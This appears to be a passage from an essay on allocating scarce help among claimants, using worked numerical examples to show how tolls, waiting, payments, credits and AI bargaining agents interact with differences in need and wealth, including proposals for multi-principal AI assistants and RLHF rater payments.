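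Screening claimants by reducing an item's value hurts the neediest most. Suppose a charity wants to keep Cara from claiming an item that is worth 50 units to her and 120 to Ana, and each claimant has an alternative worth 40, such as a second-hand coat from a neighbour. The charity could impose a toll of 10 units or delay the item until it has lost a fifth of its value. Either would leave Cara with 40, no more than her alternative. Ana would lose 10 units under the toll but 24 under the delay, because the item's value to her would drop from 120 to 96.

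Tokarski proves that when a giver has only one kind of good, any scheme that uses damages can be replaced by one that uses only tolls, leaving some people better off and nobody worse off. Damages can be worth using when there are several kinds of good and people who value one highly tend to value the others highly too. Public housing is an example, so different waiting lists for different estates may be a reasonable way to sort people. This justification doesn't apply to a health service that rations a single operation by delay, since the patients in most pain lose the most while they wait.

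Waiting can also screen out people in need. Suppose Ana can't stand for long, or has no one to look after a sick child, so that each hour harms her by 80 units instead of 20. She can now wait only an hour and a half. Cara would wait ten minutes longer, so she gets the item after an hour and a half in line and ends up 5 units better off, whereas the lottery would have produced 70. Ana is poor and needs the item most, but she misses out because she is ill or caring for someone, which may well be the reason she needs help.

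Other burdens exclude different people. A long form is hardest for people who read badly, and an office on the edge of town is hardest to reach for people without a car. Forms may still do more good than harm in some programmes. Tokarski cites 2019 work by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo that found administrative burdens can improve targeting in the US food stamp programme. A giver can't assume this is true for its own claimants. To check, it has to find people who need the good but didn't apply, as it would when testing a price.

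The charity could let claimants send someone else to wait for them, which would help Ana if she had a friend with a free morning. But Ben could then pay a student $20 an hour to wait for him. An hour and three-quarters would cost him $35, or 17.5 units of wellbeing, for an item worth 40 to him. The wait would then be a $35 fee in effect, which Ana can't pay.

### Choosing between points and burdens

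Points waste nothing, but a giver can't use them to tell when someone's need is unusually great. Burdens such as waiting reveal this but destroy some of the benefit. Cai and colleagues ask how well a giver can do by using whichever works better, measured by the total value people receive minus the value lost to burdens.

Either device can fail badly by itself. Suppose 100 claimants want a single item, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a need of 100 and otherwise a need of 1. Any scheme based on points amounts to a lottery, with an expected gain of less than 2. A burden of 1 unit deters everyone with the small need and raises the expected gain to about 63.

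The result reverses when there are many different items. Suppose there are 1,024 claimants and as many items, and each claimant's need for each item is drawn independently between 0 and 10, with every further unit half as likely as the one before. Nearly everyone will want at least one item a great deal. If each person claims a favourite and the giver draws lots among those who chose the same one, the average gain is about 6 units per claimant, compared with at most 2 if the giver runs a separate contest of burdens for each item.

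Cai and colleagues prove that the better of the two devices always achieves at least 1/3.80, or about 26 per cent, of what the best possible scheme would. If the values of different items add up, the guarantee is close to a third. Their points scheme gives each claimant a budget of points, and a claimant's chance of winning an item is proportional to the points they place on it. A giver may do much better than the guarantee, but has to know how needs are distributed to pick the right device. When claimants differ in ways the giver can see, it needs the same knowledge to set their budgets.

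The proof also assumes that a person's need for one item is unrelated to their need for another. This is more plausible for students choosing courses than for poor households, where someone without a coat is more likely to lack boots and heating too. Cai and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee holds when needs are linked, so the proof doesn't cover Ana, who needs both the coat and the boots three times as much as Ben.

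## What this means for AI systems that serve many people

An AI assistant that serves a household, a company or a city has the same problem as the charity, because each user can gain by overstating their need. Researchers have proposed making people spend effort, money or special credits to influence such systems. Wealth affects each of these differently.

### Learning from work people do for themselves

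A *multi-principal assistance game* is a model of one AI system that acts for several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which a robot first watches each person do some work for themselves. The robot infers what each person values, then acts to maximize the total value. People don't report their values directly, but they can still mislead the robot by changing how they work.

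Suppose a robot watches Ana and Ben each work for ten hours in their own gardens, then spends ten hours in a shared garden, dividing its time according to their average. Ana spends eight hours on vegetables and two on flowers, while Ben prefers four on vegetables and six on flowers. If both work as they like, the robot spends six hours on vegetables. But Ben can get the four he prefers by growing only flowers, since the average of eight and zero is four. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out the best way to mislead a robot that uses a common method of learning from observation, even for more complicated tasks.

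Their remedy works only if Ben cares about his own garden. Let β be the weight people give to the results of their own work, relative to what the robot does later. Suppose each person picks one task, and each task is worth a whole number of units to them, up to M. Anyone who picks a task other than a favourite loses at least β units and can gain at most M units from the robot's later action. So if β is greater than M, everyone does best by picking a favourite, whatever the others do.

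A smaller β also helps. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07, and the other two have voted for her second and third choices. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, so she does better by voting for her second choice, which then wins. If she also receives whatever she votes for, an honest vote is worth 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 to her and switching is worth 0.38 + 0.38 = 0.76. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this change cuts the share of possible voters with a reason to vote tactically from a third to a ninth.

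In their simulation of a more complicated task, however, the misleading participant became honest only when β was about 100. The incentive to mislead also grows the longer the robot will serve people afterwards. In an earlier paper, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note that people give more weight to their own work if they do more of it in front of the robot, and less weight if the robot will act more often later. People would therefore have a strong reason to mislead an assistant that learned from a week of their work and then served them for years.

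Honest work also shows which option people like best, but not how much they like it. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, two people value three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the largest total value, but neither person would pick it. The researchers suggest letting people choose repeatedly and rewarding each option only the first time a person picks it, so that impatient people start with their favourite and work down. The robot gives an option 1 point each time someone picks it first, half a point each time someone picks it second, and so on. Half the time it then chooses an option at random, and otherwise each option's chance is proportional to its points.

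This reveals the order of each person's preferences, but it doesn't compare needs between people. The earlier paper assumes that each person's values add up to the same total. If the options were the coat and the boots, Ana's values of 120 and 45 would become 0.73 and 0.27, and so would Ben's values of 40 and 15.

Fickinger and colleagues leave money out of their model and note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to benefit when people are unequally wealthy. They don't discuss how wealth affects the work itself, but it could cause a similar problem. If Ana eats what she grows and Ben can buy his vegetables, β is high for her and low for him. Ana would work honestly because she needs the food, while Ben could spend ten hours on flowers and get exactly the shared garden he wanted.

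### Charging for influence over training

Companies train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate sample answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. When raters disagree, they can gain influence by exaggerating their ratings.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let each rater divide 100 per cent between the possible answers. In their example, one rater prefers the first answer by 60 to 40, and all the others prefer the second by 80 to 20. One way to combine these views is to take the lowest figure for each answer, here 20 and 40, and rescale them to add up to 100, which gives about 33 and 67. If the first rater instead claims to prefer the first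 answer by 87 to 13, the lowest figures become 20 and 13, and the result is about 60 and 40, the split that rater wanted, however many people disagree.

Park and colleagues would charge raters for the harm their reports do to others, as a VCG payment does. They measure a rater's loss as the distance between the rater's own view and the combined view, plus the charge. If this measure is right, reporting honestly is always best for the rater, and the rule maximises the raters' total welfare. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or an AI company could deduct it from raters' pay.

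*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one language model, such as several hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible answers. The provider trains the language model to maximise the total score, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. Without payments, a group that values every answer but prefers some to others can gain by understating the score of its least favourite.

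Each group pays a VCG payment adjusted for the penalty. The provider calculates the payment by comparing the language model with the one it would have trained without that group. Sun and colleagues prove that groups then do best by reporting their size and scores honestly. For common choices of penalty, only Groves payments with the same adjustment achieve this.

Calculating the payments exactly would take an extra round of training for every group. The provider could instead compare the final model with versions saved during training, but groups might then have some reason to lie. It could also stop the extra rounds early, which would keep the groups honest but may require the provider to pay some of them.

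Sun and colleagues tested their rule on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, using reward models to simulate two groups. In one test, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. When the first group exaggerated its size or how much it disagreed with the second, it got a model that fit its preferences better, but its payment rose by more than the benefit. Because the groups were simulated, the test doesn't show how people would respond to a real bill.

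Both proposals subtract the payment from the benefit, as if a dollar mattered equally to everyone. Sun and colleagues also rescale each group's scores so that either the highest score or the total is 1. Neither model includes differences in wealth, and adding them can let claimants gain by lying.

Suppose an advice centre and a law firm must share one of two models. The provider counts each point of value as $1,000 when setting payments, and there is no penalty for changing the original model.

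| Group | Members | Value of plain model to each member | Value of technical model to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice centre | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Law firm | 4 | 0.3 | 1 |

With honest reports, the plain model wins by 7.2 points to 5.2. The firm could get the technical model by claiming to have 12 members, but it would then owe $4,800 for the centre's loss of 4.8 points. The technical model is worth 2.8 points more to the firm, so if it values a point at $1,000, lying leaves it $2,000 worse off. But if the firm is rich and would pay $3,000 a point, the technical model is worth an extra $8,400 to it, and lying leaves it $3,600 better off. The rule treats four people who would each pay $3,000 a point the same as 12 who would each pay $1,000.

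The auction for one item remained truthful when λ varied because people stated their values in dollars. Here the groups report scores on a fixed scale, so a rich group has to lie to express its full willingness to pay. The provider could check the firm's headcount to stop it from using its wealth to get extra votes, since four people can't outweigh a difference of 4.8 points.

A later paper, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), proposes a method without payments, on the grounds that they are often impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off in this approach between encouraging honesty and producing a good final model. The survey also mentions older schemes that pay raters for truthful opinions when nobody can immediately check the right answer. A rater with no savings could take part in a scheme that only pays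 out, though the money would still matter more to some raters than to others.

### Agents that bargain over everyday conflicts

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict with a private deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that personal AI agents could make such deals cheap enough for everyday use. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

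In one example, a family's agent sets a higher price for diesel trucks to enter their street because their child has asthma. A delivery truck's agent then compares this "clean air fee", paid to the family and their neighbours, with the cost of taking another route. Krier argues that this is better than a ban, which treats trivial and intolerable harms alike.

The fee measures how much money the family would accept to put up with the fumes, which depends on λ as well as on the harm. Suppose Ana and Ben live on different streets and each have a child with asthma. The fumes would do 120 units of harm to Ana's household and 40 to Ben's, and λ is 4 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Ana would accept 120 / 4 = $30 and Ben 40 / 0.5 = $80, so the truck takes Ana's street, where it does three times as much harm.

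This is still better for Ana than the auction, because she receives the money. At $30 she breaks even, and at any higher fee she comes out ahead, although her child breathes the fumes. She would be worse off if trucks had the right to use the street for free, because she would then have to pay them to stay away, and she has only $20.

Krier acknowledges both problems. He says wealth influences willingness to pay, and a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. Who holds the rights at the start also affects who ends up richer, so Krier treats the starting rights as a constitutional choice for democratic politics to settle.

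He also suggests that the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and demand a single price from a polluting factory. This would help people who are too scattered to organise, but it wouldn't remove the effect of wealth. If 10,000 people like Ana asked for $30 each, the total would be $300,000, while a town of 4,000 people like Ben would ask for $320,000. The factory's owner would choose the poorer town, although the pollution would cause 1.2 million units of harm there and only 160,000 in the richer one.

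Krier makes a stronger claim about need when he discusses peanut allergies. An airline can't tell a life-threatening allergy from a mild one, so it sets one rule for everyone. He expects negotiation between agents to produce outcomes in which "the intensity of a person's need is accurately represented and compensated". Prices alone can't do this. Suppose the airline normally serves nuts and each of 150 passengers would give them up for 50 cents. A nut-free flight would cost $75. A rich passenger with a mild allergy might pay that, but a passenger with a severe allergy and only $20 couldn't.

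An agent could send the airline a doctor's letter, but then the letter, rather than the payment, would establish the need. Krier's scheme makes such an exception for emergencies. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, the other agents drop their prices to let her through, so she doesn't have to outbid anyone.

The scheme also has to stop people from naming absurd prices. Krier suggests that when a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner could privately state the least they would accept, and software could combine these figures into one offer. He says that homeowners wouldn't benefit from exaggerating, because everyone would receive the same price and a high figure might prevent the sale. But if every homeowner must agree, that price can't be lower than the highest figure. The owner who names the highest figure can therefore raise the price by exaggerating,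 at the risk of losing the sale.

Another of his safeguards is a regular charge equal to a percentage of the price a person claims. At 5 per cent, someone who asked for $10,000 to accept a building would pay $500 a year until the matter was settled. A poor homeowner might have to understate the harm to keep the charge affordable.

Krier suggests several remedies for inequality. Governments or philanthropists could provide basic agents, much as courts provide public defenders, or vouchers for them. They could also give everyone a base allocation of credits to spend as they like. For matters such as a neighbourhood's character, agents could cast equal votes regardless of wealth.

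A free agent would help Ana if she would otherwise bargain badly, but it wouldn't change her λ. Even a perfect agent would accept $30 for the fumes, because that is the least Ana would accept. Credits that she could exchange for cash would lower her λ by making her richer, as a cash grant would. Equal votes remove the influence of wealth, but they ignore how much people need something. The parent of a child with asthma would have the same single vote as each neighbour who wanted faster deliveries.

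### Equal credits and unequal agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a currency for their agents to spend. The agents could bid for computing power, data or a place near the front of a queue. If two agents wanted the same hotel room, one could let the other have it in return for some of this currency, then spend that on something its user cared about more.

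The idea comes from Dworkin, the critic of wealth maximisation. He imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources through an auction in which everyone starts with the same number of clamshells. The division passes his *envy test* if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover clamshells to their own. He recognised that equal clamshells wouldn't be enough for people with serious disabilities, and proposed compensating them through a separate scheme modelled on insurance.

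Tomašev and colleagues hope that bids will reflect the strength of each user's demand and direct resources to their most valuable uses. But like any play currency, these credits show only how much a user wants one thing relative to another. Suppose Ana needs the assistant to help her fight an eviction and Ben wants it to plan a holiday. If neither cares about anything else the assistant offers, both bid all their credits and each gets half its time. Neither envies the other's share, even though Ana needs the help more.

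Users might also sell their credits for cash. Suppose Ana's credits buy help worth 30 units to her, and a dollar is worth 4 units to her. She would accept anything over $7.50 for them. If the same credits buy Ben 10 units of help, and a dollar is worth 0.5 units to him, he would pay up to $20. At $15 both would gain, Ana by 30 units and Ben by 2.5, but the assistant's time would go to the person it helps less. Tomašev and colleagues say that regulation would have to stop exchange with ordinary money from undermining the currency's purpose. But a ban on such sales, like other bans on payment, would block a trade that Ana wants to make.

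Equal credits also don't give people equally good agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people have agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run. It cites studies in which stronger agents negotiated better deals against weaker ones. Paying customers often get better reasoning or faster responses, and some tasks require more agents than an individual can afford.

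Sharp and colleagues' argument suggests how wealth could affect the auction with equal credits, though they don't discuss that auction. If Ben pays for an agent that gets everything for 20 per cent fewer credits, his 100 credits buy as much as 125 would otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more effectively, and that people without agents would need some other way to make their preferences count. An allowance for each person is at least safer than one for each agent, which Ben could multiply by running more agents.

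Agents could also reduce inequality. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy can now buy from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. This depends partly on whether websites let agents in, and many now block them. Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility of "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a certain level of AI assistance.

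Agents will also affect screening by effort. A commenter on Krier's essay points out that some obstacles are useful because overcoming them shows how much a person wants something. AI has already made it easy to send many customised job applications. Sharp and colleagues warn that rich people could use better agents to get through bureaucracy, but add that public agents could fill in forms for everyone.

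AI agents that fill in forms would change what a giver can learn from an application. If only paying customers had capable agents, those customers would pay a fee instead of spending an afternoon on the form, while everyone else would still spend the afternoon. If everyone had a good free agent, the form would no longer deter anybody. More eligible people would apply, but the giver would need another way to choose between them.

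### Language models as givers

One search found no experiments, with or without payments, in which a language model divides scarce help among claimants who may exaggerate. It found only theory, which gives some reasons to be cautious about charging.

*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) studies how to distribute supplies, such as disaster relief, when charging is impossible or inappropriate. It identifies conditions under which the best rule is to give people what they ask for, up to a cap. In its numerical tests, ignoring exaggeration could do substantial damage, especially when supplies were neither very scarce nor plentiful. This makes sense because exaggeration harms nobody when there is enough for everyone, and honest reports can't help much when there is almost nothing to share.

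Li and Qiu point out that payments usually don't work well when the giver may be handing out money. For instance, an AI system that distributed emergency grants would defeat its purpose by charging applicants. Credits for computing time could raise the same problem if people could sell them.

An experiment could ask a language model to choose which simulated claimants to help, where the claimants differ in need, in cash and in how much they value money. Some would exaggerate their need, and in randomly chosen rounds claimants could pay to mark a request as urgent. The researchers would know each claimant's true need, which the trials in Kenya and Zambia could only estimate. They could then see whether the model treated payment as a sign of urgency, and whether it still did after learning how much money each claimant had. The experiment could show whether the model would pass over Ana because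 Ben had paid, but not how real people respond to a fee.
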